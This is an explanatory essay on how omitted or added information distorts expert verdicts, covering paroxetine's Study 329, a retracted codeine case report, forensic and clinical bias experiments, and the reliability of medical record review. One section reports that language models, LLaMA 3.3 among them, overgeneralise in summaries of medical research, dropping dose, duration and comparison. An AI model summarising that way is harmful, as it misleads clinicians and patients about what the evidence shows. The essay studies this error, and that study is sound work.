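SmithKline Beecham, later part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), sponsored Study 329, which tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in adolescents. For eight weeks, 275 patients aged 12 to 18 with major depression took paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo (Psychiatric News, *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?*). In 2001, Martin Keller of Brown University and 21 co-authors reported that paroxetine was safe and effective in adolescents.

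Who wrote the article is disputed. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft from a summary of the final study report, with limited input from the named authors. If so, the published article condensed a summary of the trial report. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) notes that the named authors have denied the article was ghostwritten.

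In 2015 Joanna Le Noury, Jon Jureidini and colleagues published a reanalysis in *The BMJ* as part of an initiative to republish misreported trials. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, they had the case report forms of 34 per cent of the participants and concluded that the trial had shown neither efficacy nor safety.

The disagreement about efficacy is over which outcomes count. According to Time, the 2001 article reported a modified version of one planned outcome and four other outcomes that had been only secondary objectives. Switching outcomes matters because some will look good by luck. If researchers test an ineffective drug on ten independent outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they will find at least one "significant" difference about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Readers can't allow for this without knowing what the researchers originally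 planned.

The record of harms had changed earlier, when the events were coded. Jureidini objected that suicide attempts serious enough to need hospital treatment had been coded under a label for unstable mood. After that, every later document can report the coded figures accurately and still mislead readers. Even an assessor with the complete tables would miss the miscoding unless they went back to the forms.

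The reanalysis is more convincing on efficacy than on harm, because it applied the trial's own plan to efficacy. Recoding adverse events requires judgement, Jureidini had been a public critic of the article since at least 2008, and the team could not check the forms of two thirds of the participants. But the conclusion on harm fits other evidence. GSK responded that the findings appeared consistent with the long-standing view that antidepressants such as paroxetine increase the risk of suicidality in young patients, and that the label had carried warnings for more than a decade.

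"Did not show efficacy" is a weaker conclusion than "ineffective", the word Retraction Watch used in its headline, *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens* (2015). A trial with 275 patients in three groups could miss a modest benefit. But the reanalysis removed the support for the drug that the 2001 article had seemed to provide, which is enough to change a prescribing decision when the drug has known risks.

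In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, which included promoting paroxetine unlawfully for adolescents and an allegation that it had helped to prepare and distribute a misleading journal article. The *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* did not attach a notice to the article until 30 September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer, George Murgatroyd, sued the journal's owner and publisher. The notice, an expression of concern, mentioned that people had raised concerns but did not describe them. Keller did not respond to Retraction Watch's questions about the notice.

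Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the suit on 24 March 2026 because Murgatroyd lacked standing, and that the journal's own review was still open. Demasi's *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329* reports that Murgatroyd has since sued again, this time for a corrective notice that buyers would see before paying for the article. Without waiting for a correction, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, based their estimates on data they could verify at the source and separately examined how older trials with data problems affected the results.

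### A case report cut to one page

Omitted data can also affect a judgement about the cause of a single death. In 2006 *The Lancet* published a Canadian case report that attributed a newborn's death to codeine in breast milk, and regulators in several countries then cautioned nursing mothers against the drug. Doctors in Edinburgh soon wrote to the journal saying they doubted the conclusion and pointing to data the report had left out.

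The journal has retracted the report, according to Global News' *Lancet retracts study linking infant’s death to codeine in breast milk*. An inquiry by the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto found that the report omitted the concentrations of codeine and acetaminophen in the baby's blood and the presence of codeine in his stomach, and classed this as falsification. An editor had asked for a shorter version of the original submission. The baby's mother says the original included the data. The journal says authors remain responsible for completeness when they shorten a paper.

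The retraction did not establish another cause of death. Experts disagree about whether the omitted measurements are compatible with exposure through milk alone, and two of the original authors still defend their advice on codeine. The coroner's investigation remains open. The hospital's earlier inquiry had found no reason to retract the report, but it considered the report's scientific rigour and not the allegation of missing data.

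### Claims wider than the study

A summary can also report a result without its limits. In one trial, a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. A language model, LLaMA 3.3, summarised the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

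Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. For 100 medical abstracts, the numbers with a generalised conclusion were:

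| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 2 | 19 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking the models for accuracy roughly doubled the overall odds of a generalised conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better when asked. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, reduced the odds by 76 per cent.

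Some of the paper's comparisons make differences sound larger than they are in the counts. Peters and Chin-Yee describe LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely to generalise than the originals, but 39 is an odds ratio, and the counts, 89 and 20, differ by a factor of about four and a half. They also report that ChatGPT-4.5 differed significantly from the originals while the Claude models did not, but ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41 generalised summaries and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40, on opposite sides of the threshold for significance.

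Peters and Chin-Yee compared language models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had already written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times higher in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek than in the experts'. University press officers have more reason to exaggerate, so their summaries might have been an easier comparison for the models.

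It is unknown how much overgeneralising harms a reader's verdict, because nobody in the study had to make a decision from the summaries. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as overgeneralising, but few doctors would treat a patient differently because of it. The most consequential change, turning a finding into a recommendation, was rare in the older models for which Peters and Chin-Yee give a breakdown. Given a plain request, GPT-4 Turbo did this in five of 200 summaries, compared with 51 that lost a quantity. The tests ended in March 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models.

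A reader can suspect overgeneralisation when a summary mentions no dose, duration or type of patient, and can usually confirm it in a minute by opening the abstract. Omissions are much harder to discover because the documents needed may be in a company's archive. But checking the abstract only compares the summary with the published text. Peters and Chin-Yee also used the original texts as their standard and did not assess whether the claims in them were justified, so a summary that accurately repeated the 2001 conclusion about paroxetine would have passed.

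## When added information makes a verdict worse

Added information can make experts more confident without making them more accurate, or move a verdict in the wrong direction even though every added fact is true. Still, a doctor who reads the full trial report after the abstract usually gains something, even if only a reason for doubt.

### Confidence without accuracy

Clinicians tend to become more confident in their conclusions as they work through a case. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), the psychologist Stuart Oskamp tested whether this growing confidence is justified. He gave eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students the life history of a real patient in four instalments. The first briefly described the man's circumstances, and the rest covered his childhood, his years at school and college, and his military service and later life. After each instalment,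 the readers answered the same 25 five-option questions about his behaviour and attitudes, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence | Answers changed, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 33.2% | |
| 2 | 23.0% | 39.2% | 13.2 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 46.0% | 11.4 |
| 4 | 27.8% | 52.8% | 8.1 |

Random guessing would get 20 per cent of the answers right. The readers did only slightly better, and their accuracy did not improve significantly from stage to stage. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by seven percentage points at the start and by 25 at the end. They changed about half their answers after reading about the subject's childhood, so they had used the new material, but the new answers were no better than the old ones.

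Oskamp used only one patient, so the result may depend on the history he chose. The man's childhood may have had so little to do with the questions that reading about it could not have improved anyone's answers. But a reader who noticed that would not have become more confident.

### Irrelevant facts

In *The Dilution Effect* (1981), Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley found that people give an informative fact less weight when it comes with irrelevant ones. The earlier infusion pump example shows why this is an error. An alarm in the pump's memory raised the probability of a pump fault from 60 to 87 per cent. Suppose the file also gives the patient's occupation, bed number and dentist's name, each equally probable whichever explanation is true. Each of these details has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability should stay at 87 per cent. A reader who averages the strength of the four items, instead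 of multiplying their likelihood ratios, will arrive at about 69 per cent.

Researchers have found dilution in various tasks, according to *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, but they disagree about why it happens. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that the irrelevant details in the 1981 experiments made the person described seem a less typical member of the category. With other details, they could make the effect disappear or reverse.

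*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of this effect to everyday conversation, in which people normally mention only what matters. Readers who expect the same of a written text will look for meaning in everything on the page. That may be sensible with a colleague's letter, but not with an automatically compiled record. Telling people that they will have to justify their judgement can strengthen dilution, because they try harder to use everything. Expert witnesses are in that position because they expect cross-examination.

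### Knowing the outcome

Hindsight bias is judging an outcome as more foreseeable after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is judging the same decision more harshly when its result was bad. Suppose a doctor discharges a patient whose tests indicate a 1 per cent risk of a heart attack, and the patient has one that night. A reviewer with hindsight bias thinks the tests indicated a risk of perhaps 20 per cent. A reviewer with outcome bias accepts the 1 per cent figure but still calls the discharge careless.

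Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases where something had gone wrong. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They divided the versions at random into two sets and did not tell the anaesthetists the purpose of the study.

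The share of reviewers' ratings that were "appropriate" fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary. In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers rated the care significantly more harshly when the outcome was more severe.

Part of this shift might be reasonable, because the reviewers read standardised case abstracts, and a severe injury can be a sign of a mistake that a short abstract leaves out. The researchers had invented the injury in the altered versions, so it was not evidence about the care, but the reviewers could not have known that. They could still have answered that the care was impossible to judge.

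The size of the effect also depends on the question. In a survey based on malpractice cases, community doctors judged whether a patient should have seen a specialist. Changing the patient's outcome had little effect on their answers, but changing the symptoms had a large one.

Knowing the outcome also affects the mistakes reviewers find. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) gave 37 physicians eight ambiguous cases and a list of cognitive biases, which are habitual errors of reasoning. They were members of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they should have known these errors well. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the ending implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied a wrong one.

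The reviewers' agreement on which biases were present was close to chance, with kappa for individual biases ranging from 0.000 to 0.044. A hospital that reviews only its failures might find three or four biases behind each one and never learn that reviewers also find nearly two in a case that ended well.

Radiologists who give evidence in negligence cases usually know that the patient turned out to have cancer. In *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making*, Littlefair, Brennan and colleagues (2016) imitated this by having 12 radiologists look for lung lesions in the same 40 chest images twice. Half of the images were abnormal. The first time, the radiologists knew only that the patients had had a cough for at least three weeks. Two weeks later, unaware that the images were the same, they were told that every patient had developed a tumour within six months, and in which lobe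 of the lung.

With the extra information, the radiologists located more of the real lesions and raised fewer false alarms outside the named lobe, but they raised more inside it. They were no better or worse at telling abnormal images from normal ones, although a study of 12 people could easily miss a modest difference. All 12 did the two readings in the same order, so practice could have contributed to the changes.

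In a case about a missed tumour, the court needs to know whether a competent radiologist who did not know about the later diagnosis would have seen it. An expert witness who already knows where the tumour is cannot determine this by examining the images.

### Fingerprints with a false history

Forensic examiners often receive information irrelevant to the comparison they are making. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested its effect on five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. For each examiner, they found a pair of prints that he or she had declared a match in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed all five matches.

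A colleague then showed the examiners their own old pairs and falsely told them these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombing investigation. The examiners had agreed to be tested sometime in the next 12 months, but did not know that this was the test. They were also told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One examiner again called the pair a match, three now said the prints did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

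Four out of five is compatible with a true rate from about 28 to 99 per cent. The study also had no comparison group that re-examined old prints without the false story, so ordinary inconsistency may explain some of the changes. The story was unusually strong, because anyone who believed it had a good reason to doubt the match.

Other experiments found smaller or different effects. In *There Is No 'Right' Answer*, published in For the Defense, the psychologist Jeff Kukucka reports that examiners who believed a suspect had confessed or had an alibi changed 17 per cent of their earlier opinions. In a 2009 experiment, examiners given biasing context were more cautious than the control group, reaching fewer definite conclusions and fewer wrong ones.

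### A dispute over base rates

Forensic pathologists cannot work without context, because they often have to decide the manner of death (natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined) as well as the medical cause. In *Cognitive bias in forensic pathology decisions*, Dror, Melinek and colleagues (2021) tested whether facts they considered irrelevant affected decisions about the manner of death. They gave 133 American forensic pathologists a description of a young child who had died with a skull fracture and bleeding around the brain. All the pathologists received the same medical findings, but the child's race and caregiver varied.

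| Version | Homicide | Accident | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black child, mother's boyfriend (65 pathologists) | 23 (35%) | 4 (6%) | 38 (58%) |
| White child, grandmother (68 pathologists) | 9 (13%) | 19 (28%) | 40 (59%) |

Race and carer changed together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. The case was also invented and had no correct answer to compare the verdicts with. Kukucka, one of the researchers, considers "undetermined" the most justifiable verdict, and most pathologists in both groups chose it.

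The National Association of Medical Examiners, to which the participants belonged, demanded a retraction, and the journal published 11 commentaries. The main substantive objection was that the carer's identity is relevant. The Spokesman-Review's *Failed Autopsies, False Arrests* reports that many leaders in the field believe medical examiners must consider everything about a case, including statistics showing that boyfriends abuse children more often than blood relatives do. Such statistics are base rates, meaning how common something is among similar cases, and ignoring them is a well-known error.

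Kukucka replies in For the Defense that drawing conclusions about an individual from group statistics is a mistake, called the ecological fallacy. New Thinking quotes Dror making the same point, that the survey had not asked whether boyfriends are generally more likely than grandmothers to kill children. Kukucka also replies that the statistics may be biased. If investigators suspect boyfriends more readily, they will identify more of them as abusers.

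Group figures do bear on individual cases, so the first reply goes too far. Musio and Dawid used them to estimate the probability that a vaccine had caused one man's illness. But a base rate alone does not justify a definite verdict. Suppose a child's injuries fit an accident and a homicide equally well, and that 60 per cent of similar deaths in a boyfriend's care are homicides, compared with 20 per cent in a grandmother's. The pathologist can then reasonably use those figures as the probability of homicide, but still doesn't know how this child died.

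The second reply is stronger, because the figures pathologists would rely on come partly from their own verdicts. Over a ten-year period in Nevada, 36 per cent of unnatural deaths among Black children were ruled homicides, compared with 24 per cent among white children. Dror and his co-authors accept that the true rates may differ, but nobody has an independent record of how these children died.

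Using the base rate can also lead a court to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the boyfriend's presence triples the odds of homicide and the injuries do not change them. A pathologist who combines the two will report odds three times as high. If jurors treat that report as purely medical evidence and then consider the boyfriend's presence themselves, they will triple the odds again, to nine times the original. Jurors could plausibly make this mistake, because Kukucka and Famulegun (2024), in *"Not Scientific" to Whom?*, concluded that lay people wrongly regard these determinations as scientific and definitive.

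### Controlling what the expert sees

Several remedies limit what experts know when they first form a judgement. One of them, linear sequential unmasking, releases information in a fixed order. A fingerprint examiner, for example, studies and documents the crime-scene mark before seeing the suspect's print, which makes it harder to read the suspect's features into a smudge.

An expanded version covers other kinds of case. For a suspicious death, a laboratory could combine it with the other remedies as follows:

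1. Somebody who will not judge the case assembles the file and lists its contents.
2. That person ranks each item by how relevant it is, how objective it is and how likely it is to bias the reader.
3. The pathologist reads the most objective and relevant items first, then records a verdict, the reasons for it and a level of confidence.
4. The file's keeper releases the next item, and the pathologist records any change of verdict and what prompted it.
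5. The final report includes every verdict in the sequence and lists the information available at each point.

A hospital reviewing the quality of care could use the same steps and withhold the outcome until the reviewer has recorded a verdict on the treatment. This is difficult because a request for an expert opinion usually means that something went wrong. Mixing a disputed X-ray with routine ones would disguise it, but a court can rarely arrange this.

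Hiding information can also damage an investigation. In *Cognitive bias*, slides for a talk on deaths in custody, Dror criticises the medical examiner in the George Floyd case for deliberately not watching the videos of Floyd's death before the autopsy. Dror argues that one should also consider whether a video might guide an autopsy more than bias it. An examiner who doesn't know what to look for may not take a sample that can't be obtained later. In *Minimizing Error and Bias in Death Investigations*, Simon (2018) likewise notes that withholding background information suits some forensic disciplines better than others.

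### Tests of order and warnings

In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) tested the order in which information is presented, though not the whole procedure. They recruited 252 people through the medical examiners' association and showed them autopsy photographs from four deaths by a single gunshot. Participants also received a story and scene photographs that suggested either suicide or homicide. Some saw the autopsy photographs first and others the story first, and everyone gave a verdict after each part.

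Across the four cases, the suicide stories produced 153 final verdicts of suicide and 25 of homicide. The homicide stories produced 10 of suicide and 181 of homicide. The stories contained relevant evidence, so this difference was not necessarily bias. In one version of the first case, police officers shot a woman as she began to raise a gun. In the other, they lost sight of her behind a car and heard a single shot.

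The published counts also show how often the final verdict agreed with the story, leaving out missing answers:

| Story | Autopsy photographs first | Story first |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 94 of 138 (68%) | 59 of 132 (45%) |
| Homicide | 99 of 124 (80%) | 82 of 140 (59%) |

Participants who began with the physical evidence followed the story more often, with both stories in all four cases. Dror and colleagues suggest that order has little or no effect when autopsy findings help as little as they did here, but these figures point to a sizeable effect. People may have given more weight to whatever they saw last. The comparison is rough, because each person could judge four cases and more than a third of the answers were missing.

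Putting the physical evidence first may therefore not stop the story from influencing the final verdict. But it does produce a separate verdict on the physical evidence, which a court can compare with the final one.

Warnings alone often fail to prevent bias. Context influenced the fingerprint examiners' verdicts even though they had been told to ignore it, and hindsight bias persists even when people know about it and try to avoid it. Norman (2016) reviewed diagnostic errors and concluded that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce their errors, while helping them reorganise their medical knowledge has small but consistent benefits.

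Experts may also think a warning applies only to others. For the Defense describes a 2017 survey in which 71 per cent of forensic scientists considered cognitive bias a problem for forensic science as a whole, 52 per cent for their own discipline and 26 per cent for themselves.

A specific task can work better than a general warning. In one comparison, asking people to consider the opposite conclusion eliminated the dilution effect, while asking them to be unbiased did not. Brenner and colleagues had a similar result when they asked people who had read only one side of a dispute to rate the strength of the other side.

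### Deciding what to withhold

None of these results contradicts Good's theorem, which concerns a decision-maker who weighs free evidence correctly. Whether an expert should see an item depends first on whether it bears on the question that expert must answer, since the same fact can be essential to one question and irrelevant to another.

| Information | A question it bears on | A question it does not bear on |
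|---|---|---|
| The suspect has confessed | Did the suspect commit the crime? | How closely do the two prints resemble each other? |
| The tumour later appeared in a particular lobe | Was there already a tumour in the first X-ray? | How visible was it to someone who did not know where to look? |
| The patient died | How much harm followed the decision? | Was the decision reasonable given what the doctor knew? |

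Whether to include an item also depends on whether the expert can give it the right weight. An ideal reader would ignore an irrelevant fact, but real readers may not, so leaving it out is safer and loses nothing.

Deciding whether to withhold an item is harder when it is relevant but likely to receive too much weight, such as the carer's identity or a police account of a shooting. Withholding it permanently may cause more errors than it prevents. In the first gunshot case, 46 of the 74 people who judged the autopsy photographs alone called the death a homicide, and only three called it a suicide. If the woman had shot herself behind the car, those 46 would have needed the police account to reach the right verdict.

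## How far reviewers of the same record agree

The Maastricht committee reversed some of its own verdicts when it reread identical files, and separate reviewers of the same file often disagree too. The best evidence of how often they disagree comes from hospitals, where researchers since the 1980s have had doctors review the same files independently.

### Two-stage record review

NHS England's reviewer manual, *Preventable Incidents, Survival and Mortality* (2021), traces the usual method of reviewing records to research on a no-fault insurance scheme for hospitals. Brennan, Leape and colleagues used the method in the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which covered about 30,000 stays in New York hospitals in 1984 (*Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, 1991).

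Trained nurses and records analysts first screened every file for warning signs, such as an unplanned readmission or an infection caught in hospital. About a quarter of the files (7,817) had at least one. Two physicians then independently read each of these files and rated, on a six-point scale, how confident they were that medical care, rather than the disease, had injured the patient. An average rating of 4 or more counted as an adverse event. The physicians also rated their confidence that the care had been negligent, meaning below the standard expected of physicians in their community.

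Many later studies asked about preventability instead of negligence, usually on a similar scale with the same cut-off of 4. They differed more in how they judged causation, as de Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues (2008), in *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*, show:

| Where and when | Lowest causation score counted | Patients with an adverse event |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 1984 | 4 | 3.8% |
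| Utah and Colorado, 1992 | 4 | 3.2% |
| Australia, 1992 | 2 | 16.6% |
| New Zealand, 1998 | 2 | 12.9% |
| London, 1998 | 4 | 10.8% |
| Canada, 2000 | 4 | 6.8% |

The two studies with the lower cut-off have the highest rates. But the cut-off cannot fully explain the difference, because the London reviewers used the higher cut-off and still found events in 10.8 per cent of patients.

To test reliability, a second Harvard team reviewed all the files that had passed the screen at two of the hospitals, 318 in total.

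| | Adverse event | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Files identified by one team | 48 | 13 |
| Files identified by the other team | 56 | 16 |
| Files identified by both | 35 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 89% | 93% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.24 |

One team found negligence in 13 files, and the other team, reading the same records, confirmed only four of those findings. If the other team had read a fuller record, readers might have attributed the nine disagreements to the extra material.

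This test involved only two teams, but a larger test found lower agreement. In *The reliability of medical record review for estimating adverse event rates*, Thomas and colleagues (2002) compared three independent reviews of 500 records from Utah and Colorado. Kappa was 0.40 to 0.41 for adverse events and 0.19 to 0.23 for negligent ones.

These disagreements affect national statistics. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, used record reviews to estimate that medical errors kill up to 98,000 hospital patients a year. California Healthline's *New Study Questions Results of 1999 Institute of Medicine Report* reports that Thomas and colleagues put the possible total anywhere from 50 per cent below the Institute's figure to 30 per cent above it, depending on how many reviewers had to agree and how confident they had to be. According to *How many deaths are due to medical error?*,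 nobody had formally assessed how reliably reviewers in the original studies judged preventability.

### How disagreement inflates a count

In a 2001 study by Hayward and Hofer, fourteen specialists in internal medicine produced 383 reviews of 111 deaths at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, according to *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001). The reviewers judged that the best possible care could have prevented 22.7 per cent of the deaths, and rated 6 per cent as probably or definitely preventable. But when one reviewer blamed an error, most of the others usually disagreed, according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*.

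An invented example shows how such disagreement can inflate the total. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 deaths were preventable, and that a reviewer recognises all 10 but also wrongly calls 5 per cent of the others preventable. The reviewer will report about 60 preventable deaths, or 6 per cent instead of the true 1 per cent, because preventable deaths are so rare that even a low error rate produces enough false alarms to outnumber them. A second reviewer with the same error rate will also report about 60, but if their errors are independent, the two will agree on only about 12.

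Two teams' totals can match and still be wrong, as in the invented example, where both are six times too high. But Brennan and colleagues took the similar totals from their two teams as a sign that their overall estimates were accurate.

Hayward and Hofer adjusted for variation between reviewers and for a few very high ratings that pulled up the average. They also considered how long each patient would have lived. They estimated that with the best care only 0.5 per cent of the patients would have survived for three months or more in good cognitive health.

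The Harvard reviewers had not estimated how much life each patient lost. If a doctor inserting a catheter punctured the lung of a comatose patient with advanced cancer, they would attribute the death to medical injury even if the patient had only hours or days to live. The fall from 6 to 0.5 per cent therefore combines a correction for unreliable verdicts with a change in the question. Neither figure measures how many deaths were preventable, and 111 deaths at seven hospitals are a small sample for a national estimate.

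A critic in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2001) suspected that some of Hayward and Hofer's reviewers wanted, perhaps unconsciously, to show that errors were rarer than the published figures implied. He also pointed out that the reviewers' 6 per cent was close to the Harvard study's 8 per cent, so their verdicts before the adjustments were not unusual.

Treating disagreement as error is also risky. If one reviewer notices a dangerous potassium result that nobody acted on and the others miss it, the dissenter is right, but a statistical adjustment cannot distinguish that reviewer from one who is simply harsh.

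Kobewka and colleagues had four physicians rate the preventability of each death from 0 to 100, using a structured abstract of the case. Of the 1,920 ratings, 80 per cent were zero and only 51 were above 50. A statistical model placed 8.4 per cent of the deaths in a group that the researchers labelled "possibly preventable". Even in that group, a reviewer had a 50 per cent chance of giving a rating of 25 or less.

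### Avoidable deaths in England

The largest English study of this kind had most of the safeguards that researchers recommend. Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, recruited 67 experienced doctors, gave them a day's training and a structured form, and had them review 100 randomly chosen deaths from each of 34 hospital trusts. The reviewers graded avoidability from 1 to 6. The published counts show how much the total depends on where one draws the line:

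| Lowest grade counted as avoidable | Deaths, out of 3,400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2: slight evidence | 339 | 10.0% |
| 3: possibly, but less than 50-50 | 224 | 6.6% |
| 4: probably, more than 50-50 | 123 | 3.6% |
| 5: strong evidence | 49 | 1.4% |
| 6: definitely | 4 | 0.1% |

Hogan and colleagues used grade 4, which gave 3.6 per cent. A second reviewer judged 486 of the deaths, and kappa for agreement between reviewers was 0.45 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.66). Training and a common form therefore did not raise agreement clearly above the level in earlier studies.

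As one safeguard, reviewers discussed a death with an expert if they saw any element of avoidability in it. This could correct the record of a death wrongly judged avoidable, but it could not catch an avoidable death that the reviewer had judged unavoidable.

Avoidable deaths made up 5.2 per cent of the 2009 sample and 3.0 per cent of the 2012/13 sample. Better care may explain some of the difference, but Hogan and colleagues list other possible reasons. The later patients seemed sicker, orders not to resuscitate were more visible in the files, the researchers had reworded the question, and doctors may have become more reluctant to criticise colleagues.

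Hogan and colleagues also compared each trust's share of avoidable deaths with its standardised mortality ratio, which measures whether more patients died than its mix of cases would predict. The association was weak and not statistically significant. The mortality ratio has serious faults and the reviews covered few avoidable deaths at each trust, so this result does not show that the reviewers were wrong. If the avoidable share were 3.6 per cent, the average, at every trust, chance alone would still give more than a quarter of trusts either fewer than two avoidable deaths in 100 reviewed deaths or more than five. The British plan to rank hospitals on such reviews, which Abel and Lyratzopoulos criticised, would therefore have ranked them largely by chance.

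Agreement does not seem to have improved much since then. In *Adverse events at the end of life of hospital patients*, a Dutch national study from 2024, a second reviewer independently judged about a tenth of the records. Positive agreement on adverse events, roughly how often one reviewer found an event when the other did, was 63.0 per cent, and negative agreement was 75.4 per cent. The researchers considered this sufficient. If both reviewers found events equally often, these figures correspond to a kappa of about 0.38, slightly below the value from Utah and Colorado two decades earlier.

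### Discussion between reviewers

An American experiment tested whether discussing a case reduces disagreement between reviewers. Thirteen physicians made 741 reviews of 95 records of patients with serious laboratory abnormalities, such as kidney failure or a dangerously low potassium level. Each physician rated a record alone, discussed it with a partner, and then rated it again.

The researchers measured reliability on a scale from 0, where ratings vary only because the reviewers differ, to 1, where they vary only because the records differ.

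| Question | Same pair, before | Same pair, after | Different pairs, before | Different pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far did care cause the abnormality? | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| How good was the care overall? | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Physicians who reviewed records in pairs agreed with their partners much more after discussing a record, but their ratings were hardly any closer to those of physicians in other pairs. One pair might resolve a disagreement by attributing a patient's kidney failure to a drug, while another pair with the same file settled on the underlying disease. Partners also agreed with each other more than with physicians in other pairs before they discussed a record, probably because working together had taught them similar standards.

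If individual ratings varied by the same amount before and after discussion, the figures give an estimated reliability for a pair's average rating on the causal question of 0.49 before discussion and 0.47 after it. A hospital could have done just as well by averaging the two original ratings. Discussion may still be worthwhile if one reviewer has overlooked a page, but the hospital should record the independent verdicts first.

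Discussion by a whole committee does not necessarily make verdicts more reproducible, although Klein and colleagues had hoped it would. In the Maastricht committee, one specialist studied each file and presented it to the others. Kappa for preventability was 0.64 when the same specialist presented a case both times, but 0.03 when a different one presented it the second time.

The published raw agreement for the same-presenter cases is 57 per cent, which must be an error, because kappa cannot be higher than raw agreement. The study's other figures imply that the verdicts matched in ten of 12 cases with the same presenter and five of 11 with a different one. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the committee's verdict depended considerably on which member had read the file and presented it. The other members judged from that colleague's account, as did the doctors who gave informal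 advice in Denver.

### Missing parts of a hospital file

Reviewers can also agree because they are all missing the same evidence. For 7,926 admissions to 21 hospitals, Dutch researchers recorded which parts of each file were present and how good the information in them was. Reviewers found fewer adverse events when parts were missing, but more when the information present was incomplete, hard to read or inadequate.

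The researchers' explanation is that a missing part of the record hides events, whereas poor notes are a sign of poor care. This is plausible, since a reviewer cannot find a drug error without a drug chart. If the researchers are right, a hospital that loses charts could appear safer than it is. But an uneventful stay may also produce less paperwork, which would also link missing parts to fewer events.

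The Harvard researchers later traced 154 of 326 records that had been missing altogether and found adverse events in 2.5 per cent of them, compared with 3.7 per cent in the main estimate. Hospitals had evidently not lost the worst cases selectively, at least among the traced records. Hogan and colleagues reduced the problems of missing and incomplete records by searching hard for records and by having doctors work at the hospital, where they could ask for laboratory reports that were not in the file.

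### Incomplete reports of drug reactions

Doctors, patients and drug companies send medicines regulators brief reports of suspected reactions, which often contain much less information than a hospital file. An assessor then judges whether the drug was responsible. The dates are essential, because a drug cannot have caused a rash that began before the first dose. The assessor also needs to know what other medicines the patient was taking, since one of those may be the cause.

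Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues (2025), in *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases*, checked 290,079 reports about three groups of diabetes medicines, but could check only the items that each database makes public.

| Database | Items checked | Reports with every item | Item most often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 7 | 30% | How the patient took the drug |
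| United States | 7 | 30% | Date of the reaction |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 40% | How the patient took the drug |
| Denmark | 5 | 51% | How the patient took the drug |

Britain and Denmark may have done better partly because there were fewer items to complete. None of the four public databases includes the time between taking the drug and the reaction. A scoring system developed by the World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala gives this item the most weight and halves a report's score if it is missing. A report with every public item may therefore be inadequate for judging cause. But the reporting forms collect more information than the public databases show, so a regulator's own assessors may have more information than these figures indicate.

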